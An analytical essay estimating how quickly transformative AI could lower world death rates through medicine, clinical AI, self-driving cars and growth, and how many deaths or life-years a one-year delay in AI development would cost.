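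Better products could provide some of that speed. Amodei mentions a malaria vaccine that needs only one dose, and genetic changes that would spread through mosquitoes and wipe them out without anyone treating patients. Egypt's campaign shows how much faster delivery can be when the treatment is simple. But some of the most ambitious new treatments would be complicated. Partial reprogramming of old cells, for example, currently relies on gene therapy. On his podcast with Dattani, Trefethen is hopeful about ordinary pills because manufacturers already know how to make them very cheaply. He worries more about whether antibodies, gene editing and organ transplants can reach everyone who needs them.

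### What AI does for patients now

AI could also save lives by helping doctors and nurses make better use of existing medicine, which could prevent about nine million more deaths a year. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues note in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that 60% of the people who die from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries had already reached the health system. That would be about five million people a year who needed better care more than a new drug.

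Four large randomised trials have tested whether AI improves what happens to patients.

| Trial | Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-tracing alerts, Taiwan | Died within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Stroke advice, China | New stroke, heart attack or vascular death within three months | 26% lower rate | |
| Breast screening, Sweden | Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
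| Clinic advice, Kenya | Treatment failed within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |

*The differences in Sweden and Kenya could easily be due to chance.*

The Taiwanese trial provides the most direct evidence that AI can reduce deaths. An AI read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, from 15,965 hospital patients and warned doctors about those most likely to die. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a 17% lower death rate, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The plausible range is a 1% to 30% reduction. Doctors gave the high-risk patients more intensive care, but the researchers could not determine exactly how the warnings saved lives. Among high-risk patients, deaths from heart problems fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. That difference is so large that other hospitals should repeat the trial before anyone relies on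 that result.

*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) describes a trial in China that randomly assigned 77 hospitals, with 21,603 patients, either to use a system that advises doctors on stroke care or to carry on as usual. NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) reports that the trial's results, presented at a 2025 conference, showed fewer deaths in the hospitals that used the system.

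Trials like these are rare. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) found 31 randomised trials of AI for heart disease and stroke, and only three had death, a new vascular event or the return of disease as their main outcome. Most measured outcomes such as how quickly staff completed a scan. Faster or more accurate care doesn't always help patients. In another Taiwanese trial, AI alerts led doctors to prescribe more blood thinners for an irregular heartbeat but made no clear difference to strokes or deaths. In the largest trial, which covered 1.55 million people in Britain, giving doctors AI stethoscopes did not increase diagnoses of heart failure.

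The Swedish breast-screening trial included almost 106,000 women. An AI sorted X-rays for reading by one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died. AI also reduced the radiologists' workload, which could matter more in countries with too few radiologists to screen women at all.

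The Kenyan trial tested AI where better advice seems most needed. In 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of training, to work with or without a language model that checked their notes and suggested changes. An earlier study of the same tool by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) covered 39,849 visits but did not assign clinicians at random. Devex reports that this earlier study found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

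In the randomised trial, experts again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better, but patients did not clearly recover more often. The failure rate was slightly higher with AI before adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, and lower after it, but both results are consistent with no effect. The patients were mostly young, and only six of more than 9,000 died, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect on deaths.

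Other results help explain why good advice made so little difference. Experts judged 92% of the AI's most serious warnings to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only a fifth of them completely. Fewer than 6% of patients whom clinicians identified as at risk of diabetes had a test for it. About four in five people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure did not start treatment. At four cents a patient, the AI would be worth using even if it helped only a few people, but it can't provide the tests or drugs that patients don't get.

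AI has also begun to prescribe. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that Utah had started a pilot in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne, with a doctor approving each of the first 100. Acne treatment won't reduce deaths, but Utah also lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Quick, cheap renewals could save lives if they stopped people from running out of blood pressure pills or statins, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

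### Self-driving cars

Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, and safer driving could prevent many of those deaths without any medical research. Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis, reported that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, based on 127 million miles up to September 2025. This is strong evidence about injuries in the American cities where Waymo operates. It is weak evidence about deaths, because American drivers would cause only one or two over that distance. Waymo's cars would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that they cause fewer deaths per mile than the average driver.

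If self-driving vehicles cut road deaths everywhere by 80%, they would save about 950,000 lives a year, or 1.5% of all deaths. Many of those people would be young, so the share of life-years saved would be larger. But about nine in ten road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, where many victims are on motorcycles and driverless taxis are rare. People buy about 90 million new vehicles a year, and roughly 1.5 billion are already in use. Even if every new vehicle sold from tomorrow could drive itself, replacing the existing ones would take around 17 years.

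### Economic growth and robots

Barnett expects AI to improve health mainly by making the whole economy much larger. People in richer countries live longer, but the link between income and lifespan is strongest among poor countries and weak among rich ones. Costa Ricans live about as long as Americans, or slightly longer, on roughly a fifth of the income.

The economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers estimated in 1996 that a 1% rise in income reduces child death rates by 0.2–0.4% in the long run. Taking the middle of that range gives:

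new child death rate ÷ old rate = (new income ÷ old income)^−0.3

If income per person grew by 2% a year for ten years, child death rates would fall by 6%. With growth of 10% a year, which a few East Asian economies achieved for long periods, they would fall by 25%. Amodei's "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20% a year, which would raise average income in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to $12,400 in a decade if the population stayed the same. Child death rates would then fall by 42% but remain well above those in rich countries.

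Health programmes have often reduced deaths more than economic growth has. Between 2000 and 2023, the share of children in sub-Saharan Africa who died before the age of five fell by more than half, from about 15% to 7%. Income per person rose by only about a third, which by the formula would have cut the death rate by just 8%, to about 14%. Vaccines, mosquito nets and HIV drugs must account for much of the rest. Similarly, the demographer Samuel Preston attributed at least three-quarters of the worldwide gain in life expectancy in the middle of the twentieth century to causes other than rising income.

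Growth also does little for health if the money doesn't reach clinics. Equatorial Guinea's income per person rose more than tenfold after it began exporting oil in the 1990s, but in 2010 more than one child in ten still died before age five. An AI boom could have a similar result if most of the profits went to a few companies or governments.

Robots could help more directly. In Rwanda, drones already carry blood to rural hospitals. Researchers found that the drones arrived more than an hour sooner than road deliveries and that hospitals threw away much less expired blood. More capable robots could run drug factories, test samples and eventually do some of the physical work of nursing. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in rich countries, and would need roughly 4.5 million more to close the gap. An AI on a phone can supply some of a doctor's knowledge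 almost immediately, but it can't deliver a baby or set a broken leg. Robots that could do these tasks would need maintenance and steady power, but almost a billion people in poorer countries depend on health facilities with unreliable electricity or none.

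## How long the whole path from AI to lower mortality would take

AI would speed up some of the steps between a scientific idea and fewer deaths far more than others. The rollout lag, which is the time between the arrival of transformative AI and a large fall in deaths, therefore depends mostly on the steps that AI shortens least.

### Why a tenfold speed-up can save only four years

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. The same formula works for drug development:

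overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the total time that AI can shorten, and s is how many times faster that share goes. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, with 18 months of laboratory work and preparation followed by the average 10.5 years of trials and review. If AI could do 40% of this ten times as fast, 4.8 years would shrink to about six months and the other 7.2 years would remain. The whole path would take 7.7 years, making it about 1.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI would save only about six months more.

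| Share AI can shorten | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9.6 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 8.4 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

*Years needed for a path that now takes 12.*

Doubling the speed of 80% of the path saves as much time as making 40% of it instantaneous. Nobody knows what share of the path could be sped up. Paperwork, recruitment and gaps between trials take up most of the 10.5 years, so speeding up 80% of the path is conceivable for a drug that patients need to take for only a year or so. But Bain's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* reports that trial timelines have grown by more than a third over the past decade, and that more than half of trial sites are short of capacity.

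The speed-up also depends on which stage of drug development you measure from. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast that Google DeepMind commissioned, cites a study that found a median of 28 years between the start of research on a new drug target and the first human trial. Trials and approval typically take another eight. If AI made the research before trials ten times as fast but didn't shorten trials or approval, the whole process would still take 10.8 years, down from 36. That is a 3.3-fold speed-up, twice as large as in the 12-year example.

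### One treatment or hundreds at once

AI could greatly increase the number of treatments in development while barely changing how long each one takes. The FDA now approves about 50 new drugs a year. If AI immediately multiplied the number of good drugs entering trials by ten, and each took 7.7 years to reach approval, approvals would stay at about 50 a year for those 7.7 years and then jump to 500. Someone who fell ill in year five would notice almost no difference. By year 18, the FDA would have approved about 5,000 new drugs, as many as it would approve in a century at today's pace.

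This partly reconciles Amodei with his critics, since both could be right. His compressed century depends on many discoveries happening at the same time, while critics such as Teslo mostly discuss how long one drug spends in trials.

They still disagree about how much a very effective drug would shorten its own trials, and about how to fix the delays. The Century of Biology credits Teslo with showing that policy, rather than technology, is probably the best way to cut the cost of clinical development. If she is right, even brilliant AI scientists would have to wait for legislators and hospital managers to act.

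The number of drugs in development also affects how long each one takes. Ten times as many drugs would need ten times as many trial places unless trials became smaller. If hospitals were full, drugs would have to wait for trials, and each would take longer than it does today. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports that sceptics think the failure rate could stay around 90%, in which case most of the extra trial places would go to drugs that don't work.

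### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that every stage remains, but AI might remove one altogether. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan*, the futurist Kurzweil (2024) predicts that by the end of the 2020s, biological simulators will produce some of the key evidence on safety and efficacy in hours instead of years. If a simulator could replace phase 2, which takes 3.6 years on average, the 12-year path would drop to 8.4 years even if AI sped up nothing else. Regulators would first need evidence from human trials that the simulator predicts results in people.

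Approving a method instead of a single product could save even more time. Epoch AI notes that manufacturers can update mRNA vaccines from year to year without starting approval from scratch. If regulators treated gene therapies the same way, the first would need the full 7.7 years, but the fiftieth might need only one year.

The formula underestimates the time needed when treatments have to come one after another. Three generations of a treatment for aging, each taking 7.7 years, would take about 23 years if researchers finished each before starting the next. If early results let them start each generation four years after the previous one, all three would take just under 16 years.

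Forecasters are unsure whether early treatments for aging would lead to better ones quickly enough for life expectancy to rise by more than a year each year. In December 2024, 69 people had answered *Will longevity escape velocity follow the development of effective life extending therapies?* on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions. They put the chance at 43%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 10% to 70%.

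### Three illustrative timelines

Deaths start to fall sooner if each treatment takes less time, and they fall more steeply if there are more good treatments and delivery is faster. The timelines below vary all three factors. World deaths are likely to rise for decades anyway, so each timeline compares deaths in a given year with what they would have been that year without transformative AI.

The calculation extends the earlier one for sudden cures to treatments that spread gradually. Let k be the fraction of the old death rate that remains at each age. Then:

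deaths as a share of what they would have been = k now ÷ weighted average of k in past years

In the average, each year counts half as much as the year eight years later. The average accounts for the rebound in deaths as people saved earlier grow older. If AI made death rates fall by an extra 1% every year, annual deaths would settle about 12% below the level without AI. For deaths to settle at half that level, death rates would have to keep falling by about 4% a year on top of the 1.5% annual decline since 2000.

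| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI-derived treatments approved | Year 3 | Year 8 | Year 12 |
| Yearly fall in death rates after that | 7 points | 2.5 points | 1 point |
| Total fall in death rates | 90% | 75% | 25% |
| World deaths down by a tenth | Year 4 or 5 | Year 13 | Year 30 |
| World deaths down by half | Year 11 | Year 37 | Never |

*Illustrations, not forecasts. Year 0 is the arrival of transformative AI. A point is 1% of the death rate that would have held without it.*

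In the fast timeline, discovery and preparation take one year, and trials take two. That speed requires drugs with large effects, regulators who accept early measurements instead of waiting to count deaths, and enough hospitals to run hundreds of trials at once. The treatments then have to reach almost everyone. By year 11, death rates would be 58% lower worldwide, including in the poorest countries. Curing all cardiovascular disease, cancer and infections in every patient would cut death rates by about two-thirds. Since no cure reaches everyone, a 58% reduction probably also requires some repair of aging within the first decade.

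In the middle example, each treatment takes 7.7 years, as in the first example. Many more drugs enter trials, and a larger share of them work. Counting ordinary progress, death rates at first fall nearly three times as fast as they have since 2000. Cures for specific diseases could plausibly halve death rates by year 28. If progress stopped there, annual deaths would bottom out about a third below the level without AI and then climb back. To halve annual deaths in year 37, treatments for aging would have to take over in year 28. By then, their developers would have had time for about three successive generations of treatment.

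In the **slow** scenario, trials take as long as they do today, most drugs still fail, and new treatments spread about as slowly as blood pressure pills did. With AI's help, total progress against death rates is still about two-thirds faster than it has been since 2000. But the fall in deaths never exceeds 12%, because the rebound cancels much of the gain. Even slower outcomes are possible, including one in which AI has no visible effect on world deaths for decades.

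Deaths could fall by a tenth sooner in all three. Existing medicine and known public health measures could prevent about 12 million deaths a year, a fifth of the total, so preventing half of those would be enough, without any new drugs. AI would have to help with staff, money and supplies as well as advice. Like the earlier calculation, the model assumes steady births and covers only adults, so it somewhat overstates the rebound.

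### What AI leaders and futurists predict

In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AI might help cure all disease, "maybe within the next decade or so". Dattani and Trefethen discussed his prediction in a podcast episode, and both disagreed with it. Dattani pointed to missing data, weak financial incentives and people's lack of access to existing cures. Trefethen thinks he is more hopeful than most scientists, and he expects sudden advances in parts of science. But he thinks manufacturing, delivery and money would still hold medicine back even if AI agents could do the work of scientists.

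Hassabis also runs the drug company Isomorphic Labs, which announced $5 billion of new funding in November and said it was still moving its first drugs towards human trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). If one of them entered trials in 2027 and took the typical eight years, it would be approved in 2035, at the end of his decade.

Amodei's August 2026 forecast, that AI could make it possible to cure most human diseases within five to ten years, has a similar date. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported the prediction again in September, along with news that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. That discovery is closer to the CRISPR-like discoveries Amodei's thesis depends on than most of AI's work in biology so far.

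Even if AI does "make it possible to cure" many diseases, deaths could take years to fall much. In the middle timeline, researchers might have working cures for many diseases by year eight, but world deaths would be only a tenth lower in year 13. The drug industry expects slower change. In December 2026, Newsroom America summarised an MIT Technology Review report in which Chris Boshoff of Pfizer described AI as spreading quietly through drug development rather than transforming it overnight.

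Kurzweil more boldly expects the "most diligent and informed people" to reach longevity escape velocity by around 2030, and medicine to have largely overcome disease and aging by the end of the 2030s. The second forecast would roughly match the fast timeline if transformative AI arrived today. It relies on medical nanorobots, tiny machines that would travel through the blood, destroy microbes and take over some organ functions. Such machines are nowhere near routine medical use.

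Epoch AI makes the most cautious forecast, and the easiest to defend. In September 2025, it predicted that the drugs approved in 2030 would be ones already in trials, and that AI was unlikely to have produced approved medicines by then under current rules. The first prediction is mostly arithmetic, since a drug that entered trials that month would typically be approved in 2033. Whether the second holds may depend on what counts as a drug produced by AI. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in 2027, some people will say the forecast has failed, though Epoch AI acknowledges that older computational methods arguably produced AI-enabled drugs already. The forecast stops at 2030, so it doesn't rule out a large fall in deaths in the 2040s.

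### What surveys show

The best survey evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts what would happen if AI progress up to 2030 were slow or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast | 2023 | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
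|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 | 85 | 95 |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |

An extra ten years of life expectancy is a large gain, but much less than the AI leaders expect. By the doubling rule, death rates would be about 58% lower than with slow AI. The middle timeline reaches that reduction by year 31, while the experts allow until 2100. If the improvement came evenly over 70 years, annual American deaths would run only about 14% lower than with slow AI, close to the result in the slow timeline.

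The infectious disease forecast implies about 1.15 million fewer deaths in 2050, or a little over 1% of the deaths the UN projects for that year. Many panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much against these diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. Others thought AI might save lives by reducing poverty. The institute's summary gives only medians for the health questions, so it is unclear how many experts expected far larger effects. Experts may also be revising their views quickly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers an earlier round, found that the panel had raised its expectations of AI's overall impact within nine months.

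Metaculus forecasters are more optimistic about aging, but their answers are not very consistent with each other. On 26 October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for when the "first general AI system" would be "devised, tested, and publicly announced" was November 2030, with the middle half of forecasts running from March 2028 to October 2036. That system would not necessarily count as transformative AI. If transformative AI did arrive in November 2030, world deaths would be down by half in 2042 on the fast timeline and in 2068 on the middle one.

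The forecast on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* (2024) rose from 35% in January 2025, with 49 forecasters, to 65% in November, with 88. Such a large change in ten months suggests that people are guessing. The question belongs to *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series that assumes AGI has not caused human extinction, so the 65% excludes that outcome.

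The 2030 date and the 65% suggest that radical life extension will probably be available by about 2035. But in October 2025, Metaculus' *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021) had a median of May 2054. A treatment could be on sale for years before it changed a whole country's life expectancy, which might explain some of the 19-year gap. A related question, on when lifespans will rise by more than 0.75 years per year, had an even later median of June 2062, with a range of 2056 to 2086. The same delay can't easily explain that later date, because 0.75 years per year should be easier to reach than escape velocity, unless the two questions measure different things.

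Other Metaculus questions give a similar mix:

- **25 more years of life.** In June 2025, 100 forecasters answered Metaculus' *By 1 January 2067, will any medical interventions for healthy adults extend* (2020), which asks about a gain of at least 25 years in average lifespan. The median was 58%, with a range of 33% to 78%. A gain that large needs death rates to fall by almost nine-tenths, which happens only in the fast timeline.
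- **Infectious disease.** In October 2026, the median for five years after AGI was 71 deaths per 100,000 people, with a range of 41 to 103. The earliest forecast in Metaculus' *What will be the global annual death rate* was 102. The difference comes to fewer than three million deaths a year, or about 4% of the world total, and ordinary progress would account for part of it. Only 14 people answered the AGI version.
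- **Living to 150.** In July 2026, about 1,600 forecasters gave a 25% chance in Metaculus' *Will someone born before 2001 live to be 150?* The Metaculus figure in January 2025 was 29%, with a range of 10% to 60%. A play-money market with the same title, *Will someone born before 2001 live to be 150?*, has put it at 48%.

Overall, the institute's experts expect a timeline between the slow and middle ones, and Metaculus forecasters expect one between the middle and fast ones. Nobody has a track record of predicting the effects of transformative AI, so neither group deserves much deference.

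### Longevity forecasts that have come due

Past forecasters have made large mistakes in both directions. In 1928, the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that life expectancy could not rise above about 65, a figure that women of European descent in New Zealand had already passed. Olshansky's 1990 prediction of a plateau at around 85 has been more accurate, since gains in the longest-lived countries have slowed, but women in Hong Kong now have a life expectancy of about 88.

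Predictions of breakthroughs have tended to be too early. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 people could expect to live for more than 100 years. World life expectancy that year was about 73. In 2003, the director of the US National Cancer Institute set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015, but cancer killed almost 600,000 Americans that year. These failures don't refute today's forecasts, because neither man had transformative AI to help, but both also believed that new technology was about to make the old rate of progress irrelevant.

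The next big test of these forecasts is about a decade away. De Grey has given a 50% chance of reaching longevity escape velocity by 2036, according to the encyclopedia article *Longevity escape velocity*. The five-to-ten-year period in Amodei's latest forecast also ends in 2036.

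## How many lives a year of delay would cost

If transformative AI would eventually reduce annual deaths, building it a year later would delay the whole reduction by a year. Suppose 60 million people die each year, and AI-derived medicine then lowers that number by 10 million every year until it reaches 10 million.

| Year | AI on time | AI a year late | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
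| 2 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

*Millions of deaths a year.*

The extra deaths add up to 50 million, which is the difference between the old level and the new one. If deaths fell by only one million a year, the decline would take 50 years and the delay would cost one million lives in each of them, which again makes 50 million. The general formula is:

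extra deaths = Δ × (D0 − D1)

Δ is the length of the delay in years, and D0 is the number of annual deaths before the decline. D1 is the number of annual deaths at the final mortality level, reached once AI-derived medicine has been developed and delivered. The speed of the decline doesn't affect the result because both paths have the same shape. With a one-year delay, the late path has one more year at the old level and one fewer at the new level, while deaths during the decline are the same on both paths. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay about progress in general, uses the same logic to argue that bringing all progress forward by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with a year at the final one.

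Bostrom's final annual risk of death, 1 in 1,400, would mean about 5.9 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people. The current total is about 62 million, so a one-year delay in reaching that lower risk would lead to about 56 million more deaths.

Bostrom uses a much higher starting hazard in his own timing model, 1 in 40 a year, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. Across the whole world, that would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. This rate greatly overstates how many people alive today would die during a delay of a year or two in the near future, though it is a reasonable average over several decades because their risk of death will rise as they age.

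### Who loses from a delay

Slow trials and slow delivery don't by themselves refute the 56 million figure, because the formula works for a slow decline in deaths as well as a fast one. They only change which people die because of the delay. If a pause moves a cure from the start of 2045 to the start of 2046, those people are the ones the cure would have saved in 2045, not the ones who die during the pause.

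Bostrom argues that old and sick people should generally want superintelligence sooner than young and healthy people do, because they have less time to wait. This follows if death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives, as they do in his model. But if treatments take another ten years to reach patients, an 85-year-old with a life expectancy of six and a half more years will probably die before getting them, whether or not superintelligence is delayed. A delay would then matter more to people now in their early seventies.

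### What the formula assumes

The formula holds if we count deaths until the decline is complete, give later deaths the same weight as earlier ones, and assume that deaths would otherwise stay constant. It also requires that a delay in AI delay every later stage, from trials to delivery, by the same amount.

The estimated number of lives lost to a delay is smaller when deaths are counted over a shorter period. In the middle timeline, annual deaths are only a tenth lower 13 years after transformative AI arrives. By then, a one-year delay would have caused about six million extra deaths, with most of the extra deaths still to come.

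The effect of a delay also depends on what eventually ends civilisation. If an outside event such as the death of the sun ends it, a year of delay means humanity loses a year at the best level it would have reached. Forethought's essay points out that if a technology humans invent ends civilisation, slower progress also postpones the end, so humanity would get an extra year at the present level without losing a year at the final one.

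Some analysts give less weight to later deaths. Bostrom's medium discount rate is 3% a year, which reflects a preference for benefits that come sooner. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, values future people as much as present ones. He uses a rate of about 2% because he thinks each year brings a 2% chance of a change so large that past trends stop being a useful guide.

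Discounting gives less weight to benefits that arrive later. If deaths fell suddenly 20 years from now, the 56 million would count as about 38 million at a 2% discount rate and 31 million at 3%. If they fell 50 years from now, it would count as about 13 million at 3%. Clancy estimates that new science takes an average of 74 years to improve health worldwide, with 20 years to become usable technology and another 54 to spread. At his discount rate, a benefit 74 years away counts for 22% of its full value.

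The estimate is too low because it assumes that deaths would stay constant. A delay would add deaths in the years when the cures would have arrived, and the UN projects 86 million deaths in 2045. If AI would have brought deaths down to Bostrom's level that year, a one-year delay would result in about 80 million more deaths. But the UN also expects people aged 80 or over to outnumber infants by the mid-2030s. More of the people who die will therefore be very old, and most cures would give them only a little more time unless medicine could also slow aging.

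### Why deaths are the wrong unit

If the number of births stays steady, the rebound after a cure eventually brings annual deaths back to their old level, so D1 equals D0 and the formula gives zero additional deaths from delay. This count is correct because each person dies once with or without the delay, but it is useless as a measure of harm.

Applying the formula to the three timelines shows how much the answer depends on when the counting stops.

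| Timeline | Up to year 20 | Up to year 40 | Up to year 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 49 | 25 | 1 |
| Middle | 13 | 29 | 2 |
| Slow | 4 | 6 | Less than 1 |

*Extra deaths, in millions, from a one-year delay. The calculation starts from 62 million deaths a year and assumes steady births. Year 0 is when transformative AI would have arrived without the delay.*

In the fast timeline, the delay causes 49 million extra deaths by year 20. The rebound halves that figure by year 40, and almost no difference remains by year 80, though many people would have lost decades of life.

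Bostrom's scenario also has this problem, but it takes much longer to appear. With 132 million births a year and a 1 in 1,400 chance of dying each year, the population would keep growing, and annual deaths would return to 62 million after about 800 years.

Air pollution researchers have argued about the same issue. In *Response to "Quantifying the health impacts of ambient air pollutants"*, Héroux, Brunekreef and colleagues (2016) defended their estimates of pollution deaths against two critics, Peter Morfeld and Thomas Erren. They explained that pollution can cause a death from heart disease in someone who would otherwise have died of something else, but that it can only make deaths happen sooner, not add to their total number, because everyone eventually dies.

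*Population Dynamics and Air Pollution* shows the effect in a model of Denmark from 2005 to 2050 that removes the pollution in 2030. In two of its three scenarios, the number of extra deaths from heart disease and stroke later becomes negative, probably because some people who would have died in those years had already died.

Hammitt, Morfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost*, argue that no one can tell from mortality data alone how many deaths a hazard brought forward, even if the data come from a randomised trial. An average loss of one month, for example, could mean that everyone lost a month or that one person in twelve lost a year. The same problem arises in counting the lives a treatment saves.

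### Counting years of life

The total number of years lost is a better measure, and the formula for it is just as simple:

life-years lost = Δ × annual births × gain in life expectancy

In a population with steady births and steady death rates, the number of people alive, and therefore the number of life-years lived each year, equals annual births multiplied by life expectancy. Longer lives raise that number, and a delay postpones the increase. The life-years lost equal the size of the increase multiplied by the length of the delay. Unlike the difference in annual deaths, the increase doesn't disappear over time.

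INED's 2026 estimates imply about 132 million births a year. If AI raised life expectancy by three years, a one-year delay would lose about 400 million life-years (132 million times three). That averages about 18 days for each of 8.2 billion people, but the loss would fall on an unlucky minority who would each lose years.

The slow timeline would eventually add about three years to life expectancy. The middle timeline would add about 16 years, so a one-year delay would lose 2.1 billion life-years, or about three months per person. The fast timeline would add 26 years, and the same delay would lose 3.4 billion life-years, or five months per person. If life expectancy doubled to about 150, as Amodei thinks possible, the loss would be ten billion life-years, or more than a year per person.

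The gain in the formula is a world average, and more than a third of births are in Africa. If a treatment never reached Africa but added three years to lives everywhere else, the average gain would be less than two years.

The formula also overstates the loss if the cures would have arrived soon. It applies to a population in which annual deaths equal births, but about 132 million people are now born each year and only 62 million die. Most people in the large generations born since 1950 have not yet reached the ages at which people usually die. For a cancer cure that would add two years to world life expectancy, the formula gives a loss of about 260 million life-years from a one-year delay. A direct estimate, based on today's 10.4 million annual cancer deaths and about 15 years lost per death, gives roughly 160 million. The gap should narrow as the world's population ages.

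### When a year's delay costs less than a year

Project managers use the word "slack" for the time one task can slip without delaying the whole project. Suppose AI would have a large number of good drugs ready for trials in 2032, but the hospitals and laws needed to test them quickly wouldn't be ready until 2034. AI would then have two years of slack. A one-year delay in AI would cost no lives, and a three-year delay would cost as many lives as a one-year delay without slack:

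extra deaths = (Δ − slack) × (D0 − D1)

If the slack is longer than the delay, the delay would cause no extra deaths. Slack therefore matters most for short delays. Two years of slack would prevent all the extra deaths from a one-year pause but only a fifth of those from a ten-year pause.

Forethought's essay makes a similar point about progress in general. If only some fields move ahead, the ones left behind may hold them back.

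The amount of slack depends on whether the other stages would go ahead without AI, and some would. The US government began reforming clinical trials in 2026 and could continue during a pause in AI development. UK Biobank would also keep recording its volunteers' illnesses and deaths, so an AI that arrived later would have more data to learn from.

But other stages may not speed up until AI does. Companies are unlikely to build factories for drugs that nobody has discovered, and legislators may not change the law until thousands of promising drugs are stuck in a queue. If they take five years to act after the queue forms, a one-year delay in AI also delays the reform by a full year, even though the law would be the slowest step. Critics who point to slow trials therefore also need to show that trials would speed up regardless of when AI arrives.

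If every trial place in hospitals is already taken, AI can help only by filling those places with better drugs. A year's delay would then mean one more year of testing drugs chosen without AI. This would lead to many additional deaths if AI greatly raised the success rate, but very few if drugs chosen with AI failed as often as the others.

A pause can also delay AI by less time than the pause lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose computing power doubles every six months, even while it isn't building stronger AI. After a year's pause, the company has four times as much, so it can repeat its original development path using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety research. Under that plan, it reaches every milestone exactly a year late.

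The company could instead put half its computing power into stronger AI again and make up some of the lost time. If research speed doubles whenever computing power quadruples, development that would have taken 18 months takes just over 11 when it starts a year late, so the final system arrives about five months behind schedule. By the basic formula, a one-year pause would then lead to about 24 million additional deaths instead of 56 million.

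This requires chipmakers to keep expanding during the pause, which they might not do if their main customers stopped training larger models. Catching up also has dangers. Bostrom warns that a stockpile of unused computing power could lead to explosive progress after a pause, leaving people less time to learn from weaker systems.

### Other sources of cures

D0 is the number of people who would die each year without transformative AI. If ordinary medicine improved faster than the UN assumes in its projections, D0 would be lower and fewer people would die because of a delay in AI.

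Medical research without AI also limits how many deaths a long delay can cause. If AI would find a cure in 2040 and human scientists would find it in 2060, even a permanent ban on AI would delay the cure by only 20 years. This limit matters most for diseases that scientists already understand fairly well, and much less for aging if human scientists would need centuries to treat it.

Clancy models what would happen if all scientific research stopped for a year, and estimates that this would set health progress back by only about seven months. He attributes 56% of gains in life expectancy to science, including its indirect effect through economic growth, a figure that rests partly on an assumption that half of the gains come directly from science. The rest comes from other sources of economic growth, which would continue. By the same reasoning, if transformative AI would bring only part of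 a future fall in deaths, delaying it would postpone only that part.

A breakthrough in slowing aging, made without superintelligence, could make waiting much less deadly. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then carry about the same risk of death as less than ten years of waiting does now, because people would face today's risk for five years and roughly a tenth of it for the next 45.

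Specialised AI, such as programs that predict protein shapes or read scans, could supply part of such a breakthrough if a pause covered only general systems. If these narrower tools would produce a quarter of the expected fall in deaths on the original schedule, a pause on general AI would delay only the other three-quarters:

extra deaths = (Δ − slack) × (1 − share from other sources) × (D0 − D1)

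Narrow AI may be hard to separate from general AI. GPT-5, which designed the experiments in Ginkgo's robotic laboratory, also helps users with emails and code. A pause that stopped companies from building stronger general models would therefore slow some medical research too. Companies might also present a powerful general system as a medical tool to avoid the pause.

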